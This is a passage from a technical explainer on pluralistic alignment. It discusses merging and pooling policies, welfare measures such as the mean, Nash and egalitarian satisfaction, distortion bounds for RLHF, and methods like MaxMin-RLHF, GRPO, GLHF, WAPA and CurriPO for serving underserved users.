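The preferences form three opposing pairs: simple or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. A user who picks one from each pair gets the average of the three matching copies. Six training runs therefore cover all eight combinations. With ten pairs, 20 runs would be enough, instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations.

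Jang and colleagues trained a single model on all eight combinations of preferences, with the user's preferences written in its prompt. GPT-4 compared its replies with those of the merged models on 50 prompts for each combination, and the merged models won 53.0% of decided comparisons. With at most 400 comparisons, that is too close to 50% to show which approach is better. Crowdworkers favoured the single model, which won 56.2% of its comparisons. Merging came close to joint training at best, and its main advantage is that a developer can add a preference without retraining the rest.

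These experiments combined preferences that can coexist in one reply. Averaging Ana's blunt chatbot with Ben's warm one is different because no reply can be both fully blunt and fully warm. It is also unclear whether merging would work for CurriPO's robots. Averaging a policy that runs at 2 metres per second with one that runs at 4 might produce a policy that runs at 3, or one that falls over. A few test episodes would show which, and a merged policy that ran at an intermediate speed could suit users who want a speed between the two.

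Merging policies reduces training, but each merged policy still needs validation because every combination of weights is a new policy, and tests of the separate copies do not guarantee how their average will behave.

### Serving groups with several language models

A developer could also build a pool from models that already exist. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies whether competition between self-interested AI companies can serve users with different preferences. One of its experiments measures how well pools of language models represent demographic groups in American opinion surveys, without having the models compete.

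A group's utility for an answer is the share of its members who chose that answer. A model's utility is the average probability that it assigns to the answers of all the groups. Collina and colleagues approximate each model's utility by a weighted sum of the groups' utilities, with no negative weights. If $\lambda_{j,i}$ is the weight of group $i$ in the sum for model $j$, the group's transfer factor is

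$$\frac{1}{\max_j \lambda_{j,i}}.$$

A large factor means no model in the pool reflects the group much. One of their theorems limits a group's loss to twice the approximation error times this factor. With an error of 0.01 and a factor of 7, the loss is at most 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a factor of 100, the limit would be 2, which is no guarantee because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

For groups defined by political ideology, the worst-represented group's factor was about 7 under the best single model and more than 10,000 under the worst. Adding one or two models cut the factors by orders of magnitude, because different models reflected different groups. A well-chosen single model did about as well as a larger pool, while a typical pool needed three models. Religious groups, which are more numerous, needed four or five. For a given way of dividing the population, using more groups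 made the worst-represented one harder to cover.

These figures measure agreement with survey answers, averaged over large groups. A pool of models that reflects very conservative respondents as a group could still serve many of them poorly as individuals, and the surveys don't measure how people want a chatbot to write. The result does support choosing models that differ from one another, since a group doesn't benefit from having several good models if they all neglect it.

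### How many policies a population needs

Two users who want nearly the same thing can share a policy with little loss to either. Suppose their utilities for any single step differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and an episode has $H$ steps. A user given the other's best policy then loses at most $2\varepsilon H$ in total utility compared with their own best policy. The number of policies needed therefore depends much more on how widely preferences vary than on how many users there are.

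In an idealised version of Kim and Choi's speed preferences, users want speeds spread evenly from 1 to 5 metres per second. A user who wants speed $c$ has satisfaction $e^{-4(v-c)^2}$ when the robot runs at speed $v$. We assume that each policy holds its speed perfectly and that the developer spaces the policies evenly.

| Policies | Mean satisfaction | Lowest satisfaction | Labels per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
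| 1 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 1,250 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 625 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 312 |

The last column assumes 100 users with 50 labels each, divided evenly among the policies. Going from four policies to eight adds 0.17 to mean satisfaction, and going from eight to 16 adds 0.06 but doubles the validation work. Smaller groups also provide less feedback for learning what their members want, so with noisy labels the real gain could disappear. The lowest satisfaction keeps improving for longer than the mean, so a developer who cares most about the worst-served users will want more policies.

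Each further dimension of preference multiplies the number of policies needed. If users also had an equally wide range of preferred heights, a grid with eight speeds and eight heights would need 64 policies, and users at the corners of its cells would still get only 0.61. Three to five policies may have been enough in PREC's experiments partly because its scripted users all divided their weight among the same three features, which leaves limited room for disagreement.

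Validating a policy can cost far more than training it. Ivanov and Ben-Porat give the example of the artificial pancreas, a device that monitors and controls glucose levels, which took several years to get authorisation in the United States. Only the policies that users receive need such approval, so a developer can train many and keep a few. CurriPO saves at most 25 policies, including the untrained one. There are 53,130 ways to choose five of 25, so a computer can score every choice under all the users' reward models.

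Choosing the policies together works better than choosing them one at a time. In the earlier example with Eve, Finn, Gita and Hugo, the best single policy is Finn's, with an average competence of 0.69. The best pair is Eve's policy with either Hugo's or Gita's later one, which averages 0.85, while the best pair that includes Finn's policy averages 0.82. Three policies reach 0.91 and all four reach 0.93, so a developer facing an expensive approval process might stop at two or three.

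Counting policies is harder for chatbots because one language model that is given a description of each user can behave like thousands of different policies. Storing a single set of parameters keeps running costs low, but a developer still has to test how the model behaves across the descriptions users might supply.

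## Trading average satisfaction against the worst-served user

A developer with only a few policies has to give the same one to people who want different things. Suppose a chatbot has a single policy that produces a warm reply with probability $p$ and a blunt one otherwise. Warm replies fully satisfy the 80% of users who are like Ben and don't satisfy the 20% who are like Ana at all. Blunt replies do the reverse. Over many replies, the average satisfaction is $p$ for users like Ben and $1-p$ for users like Ana.

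Mean satisfaction, $0.8p+0.2(1-p)$, is highest at 0.8, when every reply is warm, but the Anas then have a satisfaction of 0. Egalitarian satisfaction is highest at $p=0.5$, where everyone has 0.5. Nash satisfaction is highest at $p=0.8$, where the mean is 0.68 and the Anas have 0.2. Moving from any of these policies to another helps one group and hurts the other. With two policies, one warm and one blunt, everyone would have a satisfaction of 1.

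Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether a developer can predict such conflicts before training. They studied pairs of objectives rather than pairs of users, and counted how often the reply that scored higher on one objective scored lower on the other. On human-labelled data, helpfulness and correctness conflicted on 3% of reply pairs, and training improved both at every weighting. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted on 77%, and in the main experiment no weighting improved both. The count was a poor guide on data labelled by GPT-4, where helpfulness and truthfulness conflicted on only 19% of reply pairs, yet truthfulness scores fell at every weighting, partly because the trained models wrote long, repetitive replies. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once. A developer could also count conflicts between Ana's and Ben's preferences, but a low count would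 not guarantee that one policy can please both.

### One family of averages

The three measures of satisfaction belong to one family, the generalised mean. If $G_u$ is user $u$'s satisfaction, then

$$M_\rho=\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}G_u^{\,\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho\le 1.$$

The ordinary mean has $\rho=1$. Nash satisfaction is the limit as $\rho$ approaches 0, and egalitarian satisfaction is the limit as $\rho$ approaches $-\infty$. In the chatbot example, the best policy satisfies $p/(1-p)=4^{1/(1-\rho)}$, where 4 is the number of Bens for each Ana.

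| Exponent $\rho$ | Best $p$ | Each Ben | Each Ana | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 0 (Nash) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| −5 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| −∞ (egalitarian) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Kim, Moondra and colleagues note that this is the only family that satisfies several standard axioms. Under these axioms, raising one person's satisfaction must not lower the overall value, swapping two people's satisfaction must not change it, and multiplying everyone's satisfaction by the same factor must not change which policy is best. The axioms do not determine the exponent. A portfolio of policies lets a developer postpone choosing one, but someone still has to pick a policy from the portfolio.

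The developer also has to decide whether to average over replies before or after comparing users. The table averages each user's satisfaction over many replies and then compares users. If the developer instead computed the egalitarian value of each reply and averaged the results, the answer would be 0 for every $p$, because every reply gives some user zero satisfaction. Kim, Moondra and colleagues recommend averaging first when a policy runs many times and its benefits add up. A mixture of warm and blunt replies is therefore a fair compromise for people who use the chatbot every day, but someone who asks for help once gets only one reply, and the mixture gives that person only a chance of a good one.

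### Arguments for each measure

The usual argument for maximizing the mean is that you would do so if you had to choose a policy without knowing which user you would be. If you were equally likely to be any of them, the mean would be your expected satisfaction. The economist John Harsanyi defended average utility this way. The mean is also the easiest of the three to estimate, since an error in one person's score changes it by only one $N$th of that error. The main objection is that small gains for many people can outweigh any loss to a few. Moving from $p=0.8$ to $p=1$ raises the mean by 0.12 but reduces the Anas' satisfaction to zero.

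The philosopher John Rawls considered a similar choice and concluded that people would protect the worst-off position. This supports the egalitarian measure, particularly when a bad policy does serious harm. If someone cannot walk safely in an exoskeleton, a slightly smoother gait for other wearers does not make up for it. But the egalitarian measure uses only the lowest score, so it does not reflect how many other people lose or how much. Suppose one policy gives 99 users a satisfaction of 0.9 and one user 0.10, while another gives all 100 users 0.11. The second policy ranks higher on the egalitarian measure. The measure also cannot be used to compare policies if the population includes someone whom no policy can satisfy, because that person's score is the minimum under all of them. Comparing the next-lowest scores when the lowest ones tie solves this problem but not the first.

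Nash satisfaction gives equal weight to equal proportional changes, so doubling one person's satisfaction exactly compensates for halving another's. In the chatbot example, this produces warm and blunt replies in the same ratio as the people who want them. The objection is that proportional changes near zero are easy to achieve and may mean little. For example, raising one user from 0.001 to 0.002 makes up for cutting another from 0.8 to 0.4. If any user's satisfaction is exactly zero under every policy, Nash satisfaction is also zero for every policy.

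These arguments suggest that the right exponent depends on the system. If a poor match only means an irritating tone, the mean is reasonable, especially if users can choose another chatbot. If a poor match makes the system unusable or unsafe, the exponent should be well below zero, and the developer should first set aside users whom no policy can satisfy.

### Training for the worst-off group

The egalitarian approach reached language models in 2024. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, began with what they call an impossibility result. They compare the best policy under one reward model for everybody with the best policy under group $u$'s own reward model, and measure both by the group's own objective. The difference is the group's alignment gap, which is at least

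$$C\,\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2}.$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and $C$ depends on the network and how it represents replies. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between their preferences, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the groups supply 80% and 20% of the feedback, the bound is four times as large for the minority. A weaker KL penalty also raises the bound, because the policy moves further towards the averaged preferences.

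In one experiment, most of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews, while a minority were for short ones. Trained with a single reward model, the small language model GPT-2 learned to write very positive reviews but not to keep them short.

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy has two stages. An expectation-maximisation algorithm first fits several reward models to the comparisons, alternating between estimating which group each person belongs to and refitting each group's reward model. The developer then trains one policy to maximise the lowest objective across the groups:

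$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[f_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The impossibility result supports separate policies at least as strongly as it supports egalitarian training. It compares each group's outcome with what its own policy would achieve, and a shared policy cannot match that for both groups when they want opposite things. In the chatbot example, egalitarian training leaves both groups at 0.5, while separate policies could give each group 1.

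Scores from different reward models are also hard to compare because each model has an arbitrary zero. Adding 10 to all of Ana's scores would keep her group from ever having the lowest score, so the policy would no longer be trained to satisfy her. A developer therefore has to choose a zero and a scale for each reward model before taking the minimum, and that choice partly determines who counts as worst off.

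Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this problem by comparing losses instead. They build on direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The loss is low when training has raised the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. Group robust preference optimisation looks for the policy whose largest group loss is as small as possible:

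$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;L_g(\pi).$$

The algorithm gives each group $g$ a weight $\alpha_g$ and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset, so that larger groups come up more often.
2. Multiply the weight of that comparison's group by $\exp(\eta\,\ell N/N_g)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the comparison, $\eta$ is a step size, and $N/N_g$ corrects for the group's size. Then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
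3. Update the policy on the comparison, scaling the update by the group's new weight and again by $N/N_g$.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their average losses stay at 0.4 and 0.9. With $\eta=0.1$, the second group would have about 62% of the weight after ten steps and 92% after 50. If the extra weight helps, the group's loss falls and its weight grows more slowly. Ramesh and colleagues report that, on a dataset of opinions from around the world, this weighting gave better results for the worst-off groups and smaller differences between groups than ordinary training did.

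Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the largest loss is not always the most useful one to reduce. A group whose members answer almost at random could take most of the weight while another group with a lower loss remains far from its best possible result.

Ramesh and colleagues concede that focusing on the worst group may be too conservative and lower the average, so they also explore an objective between the two. The simplest version gives weight $\lambda$ to the average and $1-\lambda$ to the worst group. The result depends on whether the developer mixes satisfactions or losses. With the satisfactions in the chatbot example, the best $p$ is 0.5 for any $\lambda$ below 0.625 and 1 for any $\lambda$ above it, so there is no stable compromise. With losses, suppose each user's loss is the negative logarithm of the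 probability of the reply that user wants. Minimising the average loss then maximises Nash satisfaction, and the best $p$ falls smoothly from 0.8 to 0.5 as the worst group gets more weight.

### How far comparisons can mislead about the average

A developer who decides to maximise mean satisfaction may still be unable to do so. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' Pell Grant example, comparisons favoured the response with the lower average utility. Distortion measures the worst case of this problem as the mean satisfaction under the best fixed policy divided by the mean satisfaction under the learned policy, for whichever population of users makes that ratio largest. The best possible distortion is 1, while a distortion of 2 means that the learned policy may deliver only half the mean satisfaction of the best fixed policy.

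Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, introduced this measure into alignment research. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, each user in the sample makes one comparison, and a user whose satisfaction with two replies differs by $d$ picks the better one with probability $\sigma(kd)$. The number $k$ describes how consistently people choose and is the same for everyone. If the set of possible replies can be large, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is

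$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{k}+1}{e^{k}-1}.$$

This is 1.08 at $k=1$, 2.07 at $k=4$ and 5.0 at $k=10$, so the guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently. When choices are erratic, people who care a lot pick their favourite noticeably more often than people who care a little, so the choice frequencies contain some information about how strongly people feel. That information disappears when everybody reliably picks their favourite.

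An example shows where the bound comes from. Let $k=4$, and suppose that 17% of users are Chloes, who get a satisfaction of 1 when the chatbot plays a sceptical audience and 0 from any other reply. The other 83% get 0 from the sceptical reply and 0.1 from anything else. The Chloes choose the sceptical reply 98% of the time and the others choose it 40% of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons. All the other replies tie with one another. Every comparison in the dataset is therefore equivalent to a coin toss, and no algorithm can identify the sceptical reply from the data, even though it gives a mean satisfaction of 0.17 and any other reply gives 0.083.

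The limit depends on having only one comparison from each user. If the developer collected 20 from each and recorded who made them, it could easily identify the Chloes and give them their own policy. Inferring how much they care would still require assuming that everybody has the same $k$.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy whose replies win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with any other policy's replies. "Nash" here refers to an equilibrium in a game between policies, not to Nash satisfaction. In the example of the Bens and the Anas, warm replies win about 80% of comparisons with blunt ones, so the resulting policy would write only warm replies and leave the Anas with nothing.

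*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a version of the guarantee that holds with a KL penalty of any strength. This version compares the learned policy with the best policy that is at least as close to the reference policy as the learned one. Gölz and colleagues had rejected this kind of benchmark for their own definition because a method that always returned the reference policy would get a perfect score.

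They found that the distortion of standard RLHF was exponentially higher than that of Nash learning when the policy had to stay near a reference, and had no upper limit when the developer did not draw the pairs of replies independently from one distribution. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), which Brodkey and colleagues summarise. If the developer caps extreme values in the fitted rewards, draws both replies in every comparison independently from the reference policy, and has unlimited comparisons, the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to $k$. This is the same rate as for Nash learning, although the constant may be larger. RLHF may therefore be an acceptable way to pursue high average satisfaction if the developer controls how the comparisons are collected and caps the rewards, but it still does not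 protect a group that is poorly served when the average is high.

### A guarantee for every group

Brodkey and colleagues apply distortion to each group separately. They divide the mean satisfaction a group would get from its own best fixed policy by the mean satisfaction it gets from the policy in use. If every reply is warm, distortion is a perfect 1 for the whole population of Bens and Anas but infinite for the Anas alone.

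If the system knows which group each user belongs to and no groups overlap, a developer can run Nash learning once per group. But real groups do overlap. A user may be young, a parent and an expert, and treating every combination of six groups separately could require 64 training problems with little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one set of reply probabilities per group. A user in several groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' probabilities, and each comparison from that user updates the probabilities for all of them. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population.

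On its own, this guarantee is weak. At $k=4$, a group that could have had a mean satisfaction of 0.8 is guaranteed only 0.39. The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members agree. If the best shared reply gives a group's members a mean satisfaction of 0.8, and giving each member their own favourite would raise this only to 0.85, GLHF guarantees the group about 0.75. It therefore helps more to define groups by what people want than by demographic labels that predict little about their preferences.

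Brodkey and colleagues ran an experiment using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The people belonged to six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. The researchers generated comparisons from the ratings and used the ratings themselves to measure satisfaction.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| GLHF with all six groups | 1.08 |
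| Serving the four coffees equally often | 1.12 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 |

Compared with serving the coffees equally often, both methods that ignored group membership raised the population's mean satisfaction but lowered satisfaction for several groups. This shows the conflict between the average and the worst-off in data from real people. Using group information raised the worst-off group's satisfaction only slightly above its level under equal serving. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by judgement, after some earlier exposure to the data. They also kept every policy fairly close to equal shares, which limits how far any two methods can differ.

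### Competition for feedback

Separate policies remove the conflict over outputs, since Ana can get blunt replies while Ben still gets warm ones. Group robust preference optimisation already allows this to some extent, because its prompts include the user's group. Users still compete for the feedback and training needed to produce good policies.

Small groups start at a disadvantage because the error in GLHF's guarantee for a group depends on how many of the sampled users belong to it. With random sampling, a group that makes up 1% of the population needs a total sample 20 times as large, for the same error, as one that makes up 20% does. A developer can avoid some of this extra sampling by collecting more feedback from the small group, but on a fixed budget this leaves less for everyone else.

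*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide such a budget. A language model predicts every user's choices from a written profile, and the developer pays people to label some of the comparisons properly. Each user's "utility" is 1 minus the mean squared error of their labels. This measures how accurately the training data represent the user, but does not directly measure how satisfied the user will be with the resulting policy.

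They prove that maximising the average of these utilities can leave a group's needs unmet even when the budget could have met them. Suppose Ana and Chloe have 100 comparisons each and the budget covers 100 human labels. The AI labels have a mean squared error of 0.6 on each of Ana's comparisons and 0.5 on each of Chloe's. A human label for Ana always removes more error, so the average is highest when she gets all 100. Her utility then rises from 0.4 to 1, and Chloe's stays at 0.5. If Ana's application needed a utility of only 0.4 and Chloe's needed 1, giving every label to Chloe would have satisfied both.

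A user's utility can fall close to zero only if the AI model is confidently wrong about nearly every comparison, and the people who get the labels must have errors at least as large. A model that predicted 50% for every comparison would have an error of 0.25, so nobody's utility would be below 0.75. The theorem shows that average satisfaction doesn't protect the worst-served user, but it doesn't show how often users are served this badly. Ding and colleagues also prove that if any allocation meets the requirements, some set of group weights leads to one that does.

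Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), maximises a welfare function based on the generalised mean. The value of one more label for user $u$ is approximately

$$\frac{s}{M}\;w_u\;(U_u+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1},$$

where $s$ is the error that the label should remove, $M$ is the number of comparisons per user, $w_u$ is a weight chosen by the developer, $U_u$ is the user's current utility and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. With $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, as in one of their main settings, removing the same error is worth about 7.5 times as much for a user at 0.5 as for a user at 0.9. If $\rho$ is negative enough, the method simply maximises the lowest utility, provided only one allocation does so. The weights $w_u$ then stop mattering, so a developer cannot both give absolute priority to the worst-off and favour a chosen group.

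The setting that gave priority both to poorly represented users and to a chosen group was tested with human labels for 20% of comparisons. Policies trained on WAPA's data recovered 75% to 86% of the average gap in predictive accuracy between training only on AI labels and training only on correct labels. However, the users were synthetic personas, and the experiment measured how well the policies predicted their choices, not whether the policies wrote better replies.

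WAPA also has to estimate each label's value before buying it, which it does by comparing the first model's predictions with those of three other language models. If all four are 90% sure that Chloe will prefer the warm reply, the estimated error is 0.09. If she actually prefers the audience, the true error is 0.81. When all the models make the same wrong assumption about a user, that user will look well represented and get few labels. Spending part of the budget on randomly chosen comparisons would help find such users.

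### Competition for training time

Once every user has an accurate reward model, more feedback does little for someone like Hugo, who wants the robot to run at 4 metres per second. He needs training time, which CurriPO allocates by giving the next stage to the least-covered user above an entry threshold. This rule is egalitarian among users above that threshold.

CurriPO keeps every policy it has trained, so training a stage for one user does not make any other user's policy worse. The other users lose only the chance to have that stage trained for them. This conflict is much milder than the one over a shared policy, but it matters when the budget allows 24 stages for 100 users.

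Suppose that in a population of 100, 30 users who want nearly the same speed have a coverage of 0.70, one user with unusual tastes has 0.62, ten users have 0.55, and everyone else is well covered. A stage for one of the 30 would raise coverage by 0.2 for all of them, adding 0.06 to the population mean. A stage for the unusual user would raise only that person's coverage, by 0.3, adding 0.003 to the mean. CurriPO trains for the unusual user, because the number of people who share a preference doesn't affect its choice. This favours people whom maximising the mean would neglect, as long as some saved policy already suits them moderately well.

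The ten users at 0.55 get no training of their own, although they are worse off than everybody else. If they improved slightly, to 0.60, they would get the highest priority. The rule therefore puts people just above the threshold first and gives no priority to people just below it, even though there is no fairness argument for treating them so differently.

The argument for the threshold is that training for the worst-served user often fails. Without it, CurriPO follows the purest egalitarian rule, giving the worst-served users absolute priority, and mean satisfaction fell in all eight of Kim and Choi's settings with 100 users. They report only the mean for this version, so it is unclear whether the worst-served users benefited. They probably didn't if most of the stages went to users for whom training made no progress.

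A rule like WAPA's would consider how much a user could gain as well as how badly off that user is. Hugo would then have low priority at first, because training would achieve little, and his priority would rise gradually as better starting policies appeared, rather than at a sharp threshold. The gain is hard to predict, however. A label affects only one user's utility, which is why Ding and colleagues can prove that buying the most valuable label each time maximises their estimated welfare. But a training stage for one user can also help others, as Gita's stage helped Hugo, and nobody knows by how much until the stage is over. A developer could try very short training runs for several users and continue the most promising, but these would miss users whose progress starts late.

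A developer who allocates training stages by coverage alone cannot distinguish a user who needs one more intermediate stage from a user whom no policy could satisfy, since both stay below the threshold. The developer could reserve a few stages for the users who have waited longest, much as prioritised level replay returns to levels not tried recently. Some of those stages would achieve nothing and would be unavailable to other users, but they would let the developer find out which of the waiting users training can help.

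## Measuring whether underserved users benefit

The measured benefit of reserving training for the users who have waited longest depends on how the developer summarises satisfaction, which users count as underserved, and who judges whether they are satisfied.

### How the choice of summary changes the ranking

Kim and Choi compare methods mainly by mean satisfaction, but they also report the Nash and egalitarian values for the same experiments. The table shows all three for the 12 HalfCheetah users who care only about speed and give clean feedback.

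| Method | Mean | Nash | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM | 0.341 | 0.183 | 0.018 |
| RM+RND | 0.388 | 0.192 | 0.002 |
| CPL | 0.188 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| IPL | 0.295 | 0.251 | 0.089 |
| VPL | 0.209 | 0.051 | 0.002 |
| CurriPO | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.348 |

RM trains a separate policy for each user, and RM+RND adds an exploration bonus. RM+RND has the highest mean of the baselines, but its worst-served user gets almost nothing. IPL, which learns only from recorded movement, has a lower mean than RM but a higher Nash value and a minimum about five times as high.

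The ranking of RM and IPL depends on the metric in most of the other settings too. RM has the higher mean in 14 of the 16 settings, while IPL has the higher minimum in all 16 and the higher Nash value in 12. The rankings differ even more among the 12 Hopper users who care only about speed and give clean feedback, where VPL has the highest mean of the five baselines but the lowest Nash value, and CPL has the lowest mean but the highest minimum.

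Dividing the Nash value by the mean gives a rough measure of how evenly a method serves its users. The ratio is 1 when everyone is equally satisfied and lower when satisfaction is unequal. For the HalfCheetah users in the table, the ratio is 0.54 for RM, 0.85 for IPL and 0.98 for CurriPO. RM serves some of these users well and others hardly at all, while CurriPO serves all 12 moderately well.

CurriPO has the highest Nash value in all 16 settings and the highest minimum in 15. The exception is the setting with 12 Hopper users who care about speed and height and give clean feedback, where CurriPO's minimum is 0.037 and IPL's is 0.062. CurriPO's mean there is 0.328 against IPL's 0.125, so most of its users were probably much better off, though the worst-served one was not. CurriPO's minimum is higher than IPL's when the feedback is noisy (0.091 against 0.060) or when there are 100 users (0.077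 against 0.019), so the exception may be due to chance in one user's result.

A method can have the highest minimum satisfaction and still leave its worst-served user dissatisfied. In the Hopper populations of 100, CurriPO's minimum is between 0.052 and 0.077. If $b_u=1$ in the satisfaction formula, a robot moving at a steady speed would score this low if it missed the user's target by 1.6 to 1.7 times the user's tolerance.

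### What each summary leaves out

The minimum tends to fall as a developer adds users, even if the method serves people as well as before. Averaged over the eight combinations of robot, preferences and feedback, CurriPO's mean is almost the same for 100 users as for 12, but its minimum falls from 0.151 to 0.120. IPL's mean stays at about 0.22, while its minimum falls from 0.067 to 0.039.

This is partly because a larger population is more likely to include someone whom the method serves badly. If the method serves 5% of possible users badly, a random group of 12 has a 46% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 100 has a 99% chance. Measurement error adds to the effect. Suppose every user's true satisfaction is 0.5 and the developer's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest estimate will average 0.42 among 12 users and 0.37 among 100. Minima from populations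 of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

The mean and the minimum also depend on the scale of each person's scores. In the next table, a developer compares policies P and Q for Ana and Ben, then discovers that Ana's scores should have been twice as high.

| | P | Q | P, Ana's scores doubled | Q, Ana's scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
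| Mean | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Nash | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Doubling Ana's scores changes which policy has the higher mean and which has the higher minimum, but P has the higher Nash value either way. The Nash ranking does depend on which score counts as zero for each person. If the developer instead subtracted 0.3 from Ana's original scores, the Nash values would be 0.28 for P and 0.39 for Q.

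A developer can limit the Nash value's sensitivity to scores near zero by raising every score below some floor, such as 0.01, to that floor. Without a floor, raising one user's score from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the Nash value about as much as raising six other users' scores from 0.40 to 0.59. The floor affects the ranking, so the developer should choose it before seeing the results.

The Nash value of a set of scores can never exceed their mean. Yet for one reduced version of PREC, without the pretrained network or the leak, Kim and colleagues report a mean of 0.413 and a Nash value of 0.421 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Either at least one of these figures is wrong or they summarise different data. The discrepancy does not affect the results for the full method.

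### Tails, thresholds and groups

A developer who cares about badly served users does not have to rely on a single person. The mean of the worst-served fraction $q$ is

$$T_q=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}G_{(i)},\qquad m=\lceil qN\rceil,$$

where $G_{(1)}\le G_{(2)}\le\dots$ are the users' satisfaction scores in increasing order. With $q=0.1$ and 100 users, this averages the lowest ten scores. It is also much less sensitive to the size of the population. In the example where everyone's true satisfaction is 0.5, the expected mean of the worst tenth is 0.41 for both 100 and 1,000 users, while the expected minimum falls from 0.37 to 0.34.

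The choice of $q$ can determine whether a difference is visible. When Cai and colleagues focused training on the hardest 10% of users in each batch instead of the hardest 20% or 50%, accuracy was lower for the worst-served 10% and 20% of users but about the same for the worst-served half. Reporting two or three values of $q$ costs nothing and avoids hiding such differences. (These figures are for reward-model accuracy, not satisfaction.)

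Another option is the share of users whose satisfaction reaches a threshold $c$:

$$S_c=\frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{u: G_u\ge c\}\big|.$$

This measure is easy to explain to people outside the field. It can also avoid comparisons between people, because a developer can ask each user whether the policy is good enough to keep using, and users can apply their own standards. However, the measure changes only when users cross the threshold. With $c=0.5$, raising ten users' satisfaction from 0.05 to 0.45 has no effect, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as ten successes. If satisfaction has a common scale, plotting $S_c$ for every value of $c$ solves this problem by showing the whole distribution.

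If the developer knows which groups users belong to, the gap between two groups' means shows whether one group is systematically worse off. Zhao and colleagues similarly compared accuracy for minority and majority users. Suppose users who want slow running average 0.7 and users who want fast running average 0.1, a gap of 0.6. A method that brings them to 0.6 and 0.4 cuts the gap to 0.2, but one that brings them to 0.2 and 0.1 cuts it to 0.1 while helping nobody. A developer should therefore report each group's mean as well as the gap.

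Combining groups into one number also requires choosing weights. If one group of 90 users averages 0.8 and another of ten averages 0.2, the average over users is 0.74, the average over groups is 0.5 and the worst group's average is 0.2. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of how models represent disagreement between people, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that none of these averages is right for every purpose. The choice should depend on what the developer claims to have achieved.

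Wu and Bodhwani also give an example in which a model's prediction is exactly right for the whole population but badly wrong for both groups within it. In one group, 80% of people prefer option A, and in another group of equal size, 20% do. The model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. The two errors cancel, so its overall prediction is the correct 50%.

Satisfaction estimates for small groups need error bars. If satisfaction within a group has a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the group's mean is roughly ±0.06 with 90 users and ±0.2 with ten. Dividing people by several characteristics at once makes the groups even smaller. Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, which moves a small group's estimate towards the overall average, provided the developer states the assumptions behind it. For a group with unusual tastes, this adjustment could hide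 the problem the developer is looking for.

### A test for underserved users

None of these summaries follows individual users from one method to another. Suppose a baseline leaves Ana, Ben and Chloe with satisfaction scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a new method gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The mean and the Nash value rise and the minimum stays the same, but Ana has lost nearly everything. A fair test would fix the list of underserved users in advance and report what happens to each of them:

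1. Train the baseline, measure every user's true satisfaction, and list the underserved users, such as the lowest tenth.
2. Train the baseline and the new method again, using new random seeds for both.
3. Measure satisfaction with the new policies on episodes or prompts that played no part in choosing the list.
4. Report the change for each listed user, and the number of users outside the list who lost.

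The second step keeps developers from mistaking regression to the mean for improvement. Suppose all 100 users have an expected satisfaction of 0.5, but luck in training moves each result up or down with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ten lowest results will average about 0.33. If the developer runs the same method again, those ten users will average about 0.5, so their satisfaction will seem to rise by 0.17 even though the method hasn't changed. The new method should therefore do better than the second baseline run, not just the first.

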